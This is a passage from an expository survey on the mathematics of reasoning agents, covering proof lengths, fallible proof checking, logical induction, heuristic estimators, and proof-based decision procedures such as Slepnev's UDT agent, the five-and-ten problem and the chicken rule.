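| Statement | Theory | Length of the shortest proof |
|---|---|---|
| Con_T(m) | T | between m^ε and a fixed power of m |
| □Con_T(m) | T | at most proportional to the number of digits of m |
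| Con_T(m) | T plus "T is consistent" | at most proportional to the number of digits of m |

The second row has the same explanation as the short proof of □P. Either T is inconsistent and proves everything, or T is consistent and can prove Con_T(m) through a check of every proof of up to m symbols.

New vocabulary can shorten these proofs without adding any theorems about the original subject. Gödel–Bernays set theory covers classes as well as sets, but proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC. Let m be a tower of h twos, so that m is 65,536 when h is 4 and has almost 20,000 digits when h is 5. Pudlák showed that Gödel–Bernays set theory can prove that no proof of up to m symbols derives a contradiction in ZFC, and that the length of this proof is a power of h, while ZFC needs at least m^ε symbols to prove the same statement, for some fixed ε > 0. So an agent may be able to shorten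 its proofs by adopting better concepts, without believing anything new about sets.

An agent that reasons in T can therefore prove that it won't run into a contradiction within its proof budget, and the length of that proof is a fixed power of the budget. It probably can't do the same for a slightly stronger theory, such as the theory S formed by adding to T the axiom "T is consistent". According to *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025), Pudlák conjectures that T has no proofs of length polynomial in m that S is free of contradictions of up to m symbols. If he is right, an agent that considers moving to S, or building a successor that uses S, has no comparably short proof in T that S is safe, even within a fixed budget.

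### When the checker makes mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent checks its proofs without error. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the rules of demonstrative sciences such as mathematics are certain but the people who apply them are fallible, so in practice all knowledge turns into probability. He observed that a mathematician becomes more confident of a new proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends approve of it. Hume added that the mathematician's judgement of his own reliability is also fallible, as is his judgement of that judgement, and he thought each new doubt had to lower the original probability until nothing was left. But a further doubt needn't lower the agent's confidence in the proof, because the agent may have overestimated its error rate as easily as underestimated it.

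Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis used the social side of Hume's observation in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. They doubted that proofs of program correctness could earn trust this way, because such proofs are long and dull and nobody wants to read them. The objection is weaker when a machine checks the proof, but it still applies to anything only people can check, such as whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

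Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a theorem that limits what an agent can prove about its own reliability. Unlike Löb's theorem, which is about consistent theories, it allows for a fallible agent that may contradict itself. Charlesworth represents an agent as a function that takes in coded questions about whether programs halt and returns coded attempts at proofs, some of which may be wrong. Roughly, if agent A can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliably a piece of software S solves such problems, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's own ability, because there is a halting problem that A settles correctly by proof and S does not. If S were A's own program, that conclusion would be false, and a correct deduction in a sound system can't lead to a false conclusion. So A cannot correctly deduce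 those facts about itself. To extend this to every human or artificial agent, Charlesworth needs a further thesis, which he attributes to the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

The theorem concerns deduction, so the agent can still estimate its error rate from experience. Suppose that it makes a mistake in one step out of a million, at random, and has written a proof of a million steps. The probability that every step is sound is

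(1 − 10^(−6))^(10^6) ≈ 0.37.

Now a checker goes through the proof. It always passes a sound proof, and it passes a faulty one a tenth of the time. If the proof passes, the probability that it is sound rises to

0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.1) ≈ 0.85.

If a second checker with the same error rate also passes it, and its misses are independent of the first checker's, we replace 0.1 with 0.01 and get 0.98.

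These figures give the probability that the proof is sound, but the theorem may be true even if the proof is faulty. If half of the faulty proofs in the agent's line of work have true conclusions, the theorem has about a 68% chance of being true before anyone checks the proof.

Independence between checkers matters more than the number of checks. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same errors, its approval leaves the probability at 85%. If one faulty proof in a hundred contains an error that no checker of this kind can detect, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong lemma, the probability can't exceed about 98%, however many of them approve the proof.

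Suppose that each pass independently has a 10% chance of missing any particular error, rather than a 10% chance of missing a faulty proof. A proof ten times as long then needs only one more pass to reach the same confidence, because a proof with several errors is easier to catch. If proofs contain one error per million steps on average, a million-step proof that survives one pass has a 90% chance of being sound. A proof of ten million steps is almost certainly faulty before checking, but if it survives two passes, it also has a 90% chance of being sound.

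### Machine checks and spot checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every inference in a proof written in a fully formal language. A fault in the small part of the program that does the checking could still let an error through, but the program isn't subject to the fatigue that leads people to make mistakes in long proofs. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems in the proof assistant Lean. The earlier attempts they review show why one has to look at what a checked proof assumes. One earlier version of the second theorem took several of the facts it needed as axioms, and another used a theory of finite sets in place of arithmetic. Lean also lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and Saitou and Noguchi report that their proofs contain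 no such gaps.

Someone who relies on a machine-checked theorem still has to trust the axioms, the checking program and the hardware it ran on. She also has to read the definitions and the final statement, because the program doesn't check whether they mean what the author intended. This is much less work than checking a long proof by hand, since the statement and its definitions may fill a few pages while the proof fills thousands.

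Saitou and Noguchi's method also gives a practical example of knowing that a proof exists without having it. They often had to show that a theory of arithmetic proves some statement about formulas and proofs. Writing out the formal derivation in Lean would have been extremely laborious, so they instead showed that the statement holds in every structure that satisfies the theory's axioms. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any such statement has a proof from those axioms. Lean has therefore verified that these arithmetical proofs exist, although nobody has written them down.

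A proof assistant has to read the whole proof. If a proof of a million lines has one bad step, a reader who checks twenty random lines has only a one-in-50,000 chance of finding it. But the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows that any proof can be rewritten so that random sampling works. The new version is only polynomially longer, and so redundant that a local error in the original affects a large part of it. A verifier reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. A correct proof, once rewritten, always passes this test. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, any text submitted as the rewritten proof fails at least half the time. After twenty independent tests, the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in a million.

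The guarantee requires real randomness, and the writer must fix the whole text before learning where the verifier will look. The verifier must also trust its own calculations, as in any check. It gains confidence in a statement of the form □_n φ. As Pudlák points out, it can become nearly certain that a proof exists while learning almost nothing about how the proof works. To infer φ, it must still trust T, and without the proof it has no argument to reuse elsewhere.

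Pudlák adds that these results concern how to check proofs and tell us nothing new about their lengths. Somebody still has to have the original proof and write out the longer version, so for Parikh's sentence with n = 10^100 a checker would have nothing to sample. An agent that wants to rely on that sentence has to use the short argument from the consistency of T.

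## What probability should a statement have before it is proved or refuted?

An agent often has to act before it has proved or refuted a statement that matters to it, so it needs a probability for that statement. No computable method can give probabilities every property that philosophers and logicians have asked for, but logical induction has most of them. If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, then for all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the proof takes far more than n days to appear. The theory gives no bound on how large n has to be.

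### What people have asked for

Researchers have not settled what would make an answer correct, so they usually begin by listing properties that good probabilities should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen such properties. The most basic are that a program can compute the probabilities and refine them over time, and that the refined values approach a coherent assignment, which gives every theorem probability 1.

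Coherence in the limit allows any mistake before then. Suppose prg is a slow program that prints one number for each input. It can't print both 0 and 1 on input 7, but a reasoner that is coherent in the limit could be certain of both until it had run the program, and only then correct itself. So the probabilities should also be approximately coherent earlier. Once the reasoner can see that two statements exclude each other, their probabilities should add to at most 1, even if it can't yet tell which one is false.

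According to other items on the list, a reasoner that knows nothing specific about a statement should go by how often similar statements are true. About 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 80% should turn out to be true. It should not be certain of anything without a proof. As it sees more instances of a universal claim without exception, its probability for the claim should approach 1, a requirement that goes back to Haim Gaifman's 1964 work.

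The probabilities should also be hard to exploit. No bounded reasoner can avoid every Dutch book, so a weaker requirement is to avoid those made by bookmakers who also have limited computing power. Logical induction starts from this idea.

A few goals remain largely unmet. One is to give sensible answers about impossible situations. In 1993 a mathematician could explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Since the proof of 1994, we know that every statement would follow by logic alone. Another goal is to let a new theory gain support from old evidence, as general relativity did from a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. A perfect Bayesian reasoner has weighed every hypothesis from the start, so it never thinks of a new one.

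### Why not all of it can be had

Three of these requirements conflict: a program can approximate the probabilities, the probabilities are coherent in the limit, and universal claims approach certainty as their instances accumulate. The conflict is easiest to see if the last requirement covers all universal claims, including those that contain further quantifiers.

Let P be the limiting probabilities of a reasoner that meets all three requirements and uses PA. PA proves or refutes every simple equation between particular numbers, so P gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0. Suppose the same holds for every instance of a claim "for every x, ψ(x)". If the claim is true, every instance has probability 1, and therefore so does the claim. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, and since the claim implies that instance, the claim has probability 0 too. Repeating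 this argument for increasingly complicated sentences shows that P gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

If a program's daily probabilities approached P, a sentence would be true exactly when the program's probability for it eventually stayed above one half. Arithmetic can express that condition, because it can describe any program's run. Arithmetic could then define truth for all its own sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

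In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the stronger result that a computable procedure that comes to believe every true Π₁ statement will end up disbelieving some true statements with one more layer of quantifiers, of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture, that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two, has this form. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski's result requires only a very weak form of coherence and a reasoner that avoids certainty about unproved statements.

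Logical induction gives up the requirement about universal claims. If ZFC is consistent, the 745-state machine described earlier never halts, but ZFC can't prove that it never halts. For each n, an inductor that learns from ZFC's theorems will become practically certain that the machine is still running after n steps, but its probability that the machine never halts will settle below 1.

### Earlier proposals

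Gaifman's 1964 paper also gave the standard definition of coherence for sentences. It has three conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 if T proves φ.
- P(φ) = 0 if T refutes φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

Any assignment that meets these conditions amounts to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of settling every sentence that T leaves open. The conditions don't determine which distribution to use, and only a logically omniscient reasoner could satisfy them. In 2004 Gaifman considered reasoners with limited deductive power and required coherence only over a limited set of sentences and deductions. Such a reasoner can be unsure about a remote digit of π, but its probabilities depend on which sentences and deductions the set includes.

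In 2012, Demski proposed a distribution based on building a theory at random. The process draws sentences, short ones more often than long ones, and keeps each one that is consistent with T and with those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that the finished theory contains φ. Every sentence that T doesn't refute has some chance of being drawn first, so its probability is above zero. No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, but a program can keep looking for contradictions and revise its estimates whenever it finds one. These estimates converge to a coherent limit, but the estimate for a hard theorem isn't guaranteed to be accurate before the program finds a proof.

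Marcus Hutter and colleagues showed in 2013 that some coherent distributions avoid unjustified certainty and meet the requirement about universal claims. Sawin and Demski's result implies that no program can approximate any of these distributions.

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal aimed for an algorithm that could run in a reasonable time. He relaxed coherence in the same way Hacking did. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves the same gap, since it doesn't determine the probabilities before the reasoner has proved the implications.

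A program can easily get the theorems right in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and raising it to 1 on finding a proof. The hard part is assigning a good probability to a sentence before finding a proof.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction divides time into days. A deductive process publishes a growing finite list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner must explicitly write down a probability for each of finitely many sentences, because the framework is meant to separate what the reasoner already knows from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen or twenty 1s is even.

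Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at its stated price. A trader is a rule that places orders each day based on the prices up to and including that day's. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose rule for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

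Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, at a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has confirmed that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" are worthless. The trader is then 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true, because it owes $1 on the Goldbach share it sold, and $1.53 ahead if the conjecture is false.

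Goldbach's conjecture may never be settled, so the framework uses "worlds" to value a trader's holdings while some shares are still unsettled. A world makes every sentence either true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true. A plausible world may still be impossible. For example, until the deductive process has published enough theorems, some plausible worlds make the 87,653rd digit of π both even and odd.

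Let H_n be everything the trader holds after day n, including its cash or debt, and let W(H_n) be the value of these holdings in world W. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of numbers

W(H_n), for all days n and all worlds W that are plausible on day n,

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader's possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow forever. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

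If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. When the deductive process publishes the theorem on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that T neither proves nor refutes. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The criterion can therefore enforce coherence even among independent sentences.

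### Why trades must be continuous

Prices on day n depend on what the traders will do that day, which in turn depends on the prices. This circular dependence may have no solution if traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and each share is worth a dollar; otherwise, χ is false and its shares are worthless. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would therefore profit whatever the price was.

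The framework therefore requires that a small change in prices make only a small change in a trader's orders. A trader can't buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents, but it can buy nothing at 50 cents, half a share at 49.5 cents and a whole share at 49 cents or less. If it buys χ at low prices and sells it at high ones, it must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders have access to prices only to a finite precision. This continuity also lets an inductor have accurate beliefs about its own prices.

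### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm has to resist infinitely many traders at once. It begins by listing programs, each paired with a polynomial that limits how long the program may run each day. If a program doesn't produce a valid order in time, it trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.

Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget. With a budget of b dollars, it scales down any order that could leave the trader more than b dollars in debt in some plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader might have to risk, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole number b. It then combines all the copies into a single large trader. The copy of trader k with budget b enters at a scale of 2^(−k−b), and on day n only the first n traders take part. The copies' combined losses can never exceed

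the sum over all k and b of b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars.

So if any trader on the list can make unlimited gains on a limited budget, the combined trader can too. Its gains are much smaller, but they still grow without limit.

The last step is to choose prices that stop the combined trader from making money. Take any list of prices for the sentences it might trade that day, and adjust each price by the rule

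new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy at the old prices,

where a sale counts as a negative purchase and the result is cut off at 0 and 1. Adding shares to prices looks odd, but the rule is continuous and always turns one list of prices between 0 and 1 into another. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already $1, since otherwise the purchase would push the price up. It sells a sentence only if the price is already zero. Neither kind of trade can make a profit in any world.

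A program may not be able to find these prices exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1. The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

An individual trader can still make large gains for a while. The tenth trader on the list, with a budget of $5, has a scale of 2^(−15), or 1 in 32,768. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the other copies can offset at most $2 of profit, so the argument limits this trader's gains only to about $98,000. For the thousandth trader with the same budget, the limit is about 10^303 dollars.

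### Believing a theorem before its proof arrives

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise buy repeatedly when it was low and sell when it was high. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent, and that for independent sentences they stay away from 0 and 1 by a margin that depends on the sentence's complexity. For example, a trader could buy one share of an independent sentence when its price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, all of them worth $1 in some plausible world.

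Provability induction is a theorem about what happens before the limit. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be a list of theorems of T, and suppose that a program can write down the nth in a time polynomial in n. If P_n is the inductor's probability on day n, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

The program must be able to write the sentences quickly, but their proofs can be as long as they like.

Suppose the program prg always prints 0, 1 or 2, but T can't prove this for all inputs at once. Let φ_n be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Running prg on input n gives a proof of φ_n in T, so every φ_n is a theorem. Writing down φ_n takes almost no time, but suppose the run is so long that the proof appears only on day 2^n, which is about day 10^30 for φ₁₀₀. Provability induction implies that from some n onwards, the inductor gives φ_n a probability above 99% by day n.

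The proof describes a trader that would exploit any prices that failed to do this. Suppose P_n(φ_n) fell below 99% infinitely often. The trader waits for a day n when this happens and buys one share of φ_n. It holds the share until the deductive process publishes a proof, then looks for the next underpriced sentence. Every sentence on the list is a theorem, so every share eventually pays $1 and each purchase earns at least one cent. The trader never has more than $1 at risk, and its gains grow without limit. Since no efficient trader exploits a logical inductor, the price can fall below 99% only finitely often. The full proof also makes the trades continuous and limits the time the trader spends each day checking which shares have paid out.

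Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust new ones that he could not prove.

The inductor also eventually keeps up with two sentences a day, or with the first n² sentences by day n, because taking every second sentence from the list gives another list that a program can write quickly. Once its probabilities for a list of theorems are close to 1, they stay there.

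The inductor also learns how statements are related when it can't tell which of them are true. In the example, its probabilities for "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" come to total about 1 by day n. If exactly three of every seven sentences are true but it is hard to say which three, the seven probabilities come to total about 3. A trader can enforce this without knowing what the sentences mean, by buying or selling one share of each whenever the total is wrong.

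| Method | A program can approximate it | Coherent in the limit | Universal claims approach 1 | Theorems believed before their proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski (2012) | yes | yes | no | no guarantee |
| Hutter and colleagues (2013) | no | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Logical induction | yes | yes | no | yes, from some unknown day |

### Distant digits of π

Provability induction doesn't help when the true and false sentences in a list follow no recognisable pattern. For example, let φ_n be the statement that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position depends on n. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the position with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that when n is 4 the position is already far too large to write in decimal. φ_n is still short because the position is written using the function's name.

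Such a list is pseudorandom with frequency p if no trader could pick out an infinite part of it where the sentences are true more or less often than p. More exactly, a trader gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend on the prices, and the weights must have an infinite sum. For every such choice of weights, the weighted share of true sentences must approach p. If the list is pseudorandom in this sense, the inductor's probability P_n(φ_n) also approaches p.

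If one in ten of these digits is a 7 and no trader can do better than chance, then p is 10%. Suppose the inductor kept pricing these sentences at 8 cents. A trader could buy shares at that price, and about one in ten would pay a dollar, for an average profit of two cents per share. If the price kept returning to 12 cents, the trader could sell instead. The trader has to limit how many unsettled shares it holds, since a long run of bad luck could otherwise put it arbitrarily deep in debt. For any particular digit, the probability eventually moves from 10% to 0 or 1, when the deductive process settles whether the digit is a 7.

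The result assumes that the digits are unpredictable, which nobody has proved. If an efficient method for predicting them exists, some trader uses it, and the inductor's probabilities will come to reflect it.

Good probabilities don't always look well calibrated. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own unpredictable digit. All the sentences in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digit should give each sentence 50%. But each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so after a block of true sentences, at least nine-tenths of all the sentences so far are true, and after a block of false ones, at most a tenth are. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore guarantee calibration only where the frequency of true sentences settles down. If it settles among the sentences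 given a probability of about 80%, it settles at about 80%. They also guarantee unbiased predictions where the reasoner can learn the outcome of each prediction before making the next.

### What the guarantees leave out

These guarantees all begin on some day N that the theorems don't specify. An inductor whose probabilities on the first billion days are replaced with zeros is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a billion days. An agent with a deadline therefore can't conclude from the criterion alone that any probability it has today is reasonable.

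The trader in the proof of provability induction shows how slow learning could be. Suppose it buys a share of φ₅ on day 5 and the proof of φ₅ arrives on day 32. If it makes its next purchase on day 33, it has to wait for that sentence's proof until day 2^33, more than eight billion days later. Other traders can detect the same mispricing faster, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose this one because it makes provability induction easy to prove.

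For single theorems, they prove that no computable bound exists. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the inductor's probability for φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. Then one could decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day past the calculated bound on which the probability is at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting probability is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory with enough arithmetic, so there is no such bound.

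The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To choose a day's prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each against every way of making the traded sentences true or false. With 300 sentences, there are about 10^90 ways. Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, to be compared with Solomonoff's uncomputable method for predicting observations, and they leave open whether a simplified version with a small set of fast traders would work well in practice. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. The algorithm finds its prices by search and gives no reasons for them that a person could examine.

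Nobody can direct the algorithm to a particular question either, because it works through its list of traders in a fixed order. An agent that needs to know about Goldbach's conjecture by Friday can't make it focus on related sentences. Deciding what is worth thinking about, and for how long, is a separate problem.

### Estimators with other guarantees

Vadim Kosoy and Alexander Appel took a different approach in 2016, based on average error. Suppose someone draws yes-or-no questions x of size k at random from a known distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

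E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over the distribution and ε(k) shrinks as k grows.

For example, the questions might ask whether the smaller of two large random primes ends in 3, given only their product. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often. If no efficient method can use the product to improve on those odds, an optimal estimator gives a probability of about one in four for nearly all of these questions.

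This guarantee covers only questions from the chosen distribution, and it allows bad answers to a few of them. A logical inductor needs no distribution and covers every list of sentences that a program can write quickly. But an optimal estimator must run in polynomial time, while the known algorithm for logical induction is far slower. Both guarantees are about the long run, so ε(k) may be large for the size of problem the agent faces.

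In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic estimators, which are closer to how mathematicians reason about conjectures. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The arguments can be much weaker than proofs. The estimator's central principle is a presumption of independence, which treats two facts as unrelated until an argument connects them.

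The twin prime conjecture is an example. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, about one n in (ln N)² would begin a twin pair, and there would be infinitely many pairs. But the same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, and the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Accounting for parity reduces the estimator's estimate for later neighbouring pairs to zero and doubles its estimate for twin primes, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 multiplies the twin prime estimate by three-quarters. After corrections for all primes, the estimate is about 1.32 in (ln N)², which agrees closely with actual counts.

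This gives an agent with a deadline a number it can use today, along with the reasons for it. But the agent loses the protection that a logical inductor eventually offers, since a new argument can move the estimate further from the truth, and someone who selects the arguments can bias the result. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed properties that a good general estimator should have but left open whether any algorithm has them all. In 2024 they and two colleagues argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A logical inductor has a related property in the long run, because a trader could profit from any error the trader could efficiently predict.

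## How does an agent that acts on proofs choose, and how can its own proofs mislead it?

An agent can choose by looking for proofs about what each of its actions would lead to, then taking the action with the best proved result. It can choose badly even if every proof it finds is valid and its theory is sound, because a statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this result" may be true only because the agent doesn't take the action.

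### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev described such a procedure on LessWrong, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He was building on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy by asking what would follow if its own program followed that policy. In Slepnev's version the world is a program U() that returns a number, the agent's utility, and the agent is a program A() that U() calls. The agent has the source code of both, so all its uncertainty is logical. In pseudocode, with a default for the case where the search finds nothing, the procedure is:

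```
A():
    for each action a and each outcome u:
        search for a proof in T, of at most k symbols, of
            "if A() = a, then U() = u"
    if the search found any such proof:
        return the action with the highest proved outcome
    otherwise:
        return a default action
```

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in a second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can take the second box alone or both boxes. In Slepnev's program, the predictor runs A() to make its prediction, so U() calls A() twice, once to fill the box and once to determine what the agent takes. T can prove from the code of U() alone that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. The agent therefore takes only the second box.

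The agent takes only one of the two actions, so one of these theorems has a false condition. In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after "then". Slepnev argued that this does no harm here. The agent makes a theorem's condition true by acting on it, so if T is sound, the agent gets the outcome it expected. And if T could easily refute the claim that the agent takes both boxes, it could also prove that taking both yields a billion dollars. An agent that considered this outcome would then take both boxes, and T would have proved something false.

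A reader asked what the proofs add, since one could replace every call to A() in U() with each possible action in turn, run the resulting programs, and pick the action with the best outcome. Slepnev replied that the proofs add little in simple cases, but that the agent can also handle a world that calls a different program, as long as T proves that the program returns the same value as A(), so nobody has to mark where the agent's copies are.

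### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. U() returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and 10 if it takes the $10 bill, and both facts have short proofs. If k is large enough for the agent to find both proofs, the agent in the pseudocode takes the $10 bill, because it collects every proof it can find before comparing outcomes.

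An agent that stops at the first outcome it proves for each bill can choose the wrong bill. If T proves that the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, T also proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 0". If the agent finds a proof of this first, it takes the $5 bill, which makes the theorem true. A valid proof like this, whose conclusion holds only because the agent doesn't take the action, is called spurious.

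This reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem can make it work. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives the agent an oracle that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given sentence, so proof length doesn't matter. For each bill, the agent asks about the possible outcomes in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. Suppose it asks about $0 first for the $10 bill, and about $5 first for the $5 bill. PA then proves each of these lines:

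1. □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), since the agent takes only one bill.
2. □(A() ≠ 10) → □(if A() = 10, then U() = 0), since the condition is false.
3. If □(if A() = 10, then U() = 0), the agent records $0 for the $10 bill, since it asks about $0 first.
4. The agent records $5 for the $5 bill, since it asks about $5 first and PA proves that outcome.
5. □(A() = 5) → A() = 5, from 1 to 4.
6. A() = 5, by Löb's theorem.

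PA is sound, so the agent really does take the $5 bill.

Lines 3 and 4 depend on the order of the search. Without line 3, PA could prove that if the agent provably takes $5, then a proof of the $0 outcome exists, but it couldn't prove that the agent acts on that proof. The argument can't work for every search order, because if it also worked with the bills swapped, PA would prove that the agent takes each of them and would be inconsistent.

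*Embedded Agency* gives a version without an oracle. The agent searches for a limited time and takes the $10 bill unless it proves that the $5 bill is better. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5 bill, which makes both halves of S true. T can prove this, so by a bounded form of Löb's theorem, S has a proof short enough for the agent to find if it searches for long enough. The agent therefore takes the $10 bill if it searches very little, and always takes the $5 bill if it searches a lot.

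A valid proof from someone else can have the same effect. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks it, and takes an action if the proof shows that the action is best. The other program looks for a proof of X, which states that taking the $5 bill yields $5 and that not taking it yields at most $5. If X has a proof, the program passes it to the agent, the agent takes the $5 bill, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X does have a proof. The agent is right to believe X, but X is a bad reason to take the $5 bill. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

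Spurious proofs can also be shorter than genuine ones. Slepnev considers a world that runs a long computation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof that the $10 bill yields $10 has to follow this computation, but the spurious proof does not. An agent that checks short proofs first may therefore find the spurious proof long before the genuine one.

### How the order of search decides the action

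Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly what his agent does, whatever order it asks its questions in. For each action, the agent records either the true outcome or the first outcome it asked about. If it recorded any other outcome, PA would have proved two different outcomes for the same action, and so would have proved that the agent doesn't take that action. PA would then prove every outcome for the action, so the agent would have recorded the first one it asked about instead.

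With two actions, the agent wrongly takes the one that pays less if the first outcome it asks about for the better action is lower than two numbers: the true outcome of the worse action and the first outcome it asks about for the worse action. Otherwise it takes the better action. For the two bills, with ties going to the $10 bill, this gives:

| First outcome it asks about for the $5 bill | First outcome it asks about for the $10 bill | Bill it takes |
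|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $5 bill, so the agent records $0 for that bill.

If the agent knows only the possible actions and outcomes, the only strategy that guarantees the best action in every such world is to ask about the highest possible outcome first for every action. Under any other strategy, the first question about at least one action concerns a lower outcome. Suppose b is the action whose first question concerns the lowest outcome, say $20. If another action really pays more than $20, the agent never takes b, even if b pays a million.

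If no outcome is highest, the agent can begin by checking whether any action provably leads to an imaginary outcome better than all the others. PA can prove that an action leads to this outcome only by proving that the agent doesn't take the action. So the agent is in effect checking whether it provably won't take an action, and preferring that action if so.

### Taking the action one has proved one won't take

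Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov had already built this check into an agent, which Slepnev describes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before it looks at outcomes, the agent checks whether T proves A() ≠ a for some action a. If so, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule.

If T is sound, the agent never uses the rule, because using it would mean taking an action that T had proved the agent doesn't take. The rule also prevents spurious proofs. Suppose T proved that taking the $10 bill yields $0. T also proves that taking it yields $10, so T would prove that the agent doesn't take it. The agent would then take it because of the rule, which can't happen if T is sound.

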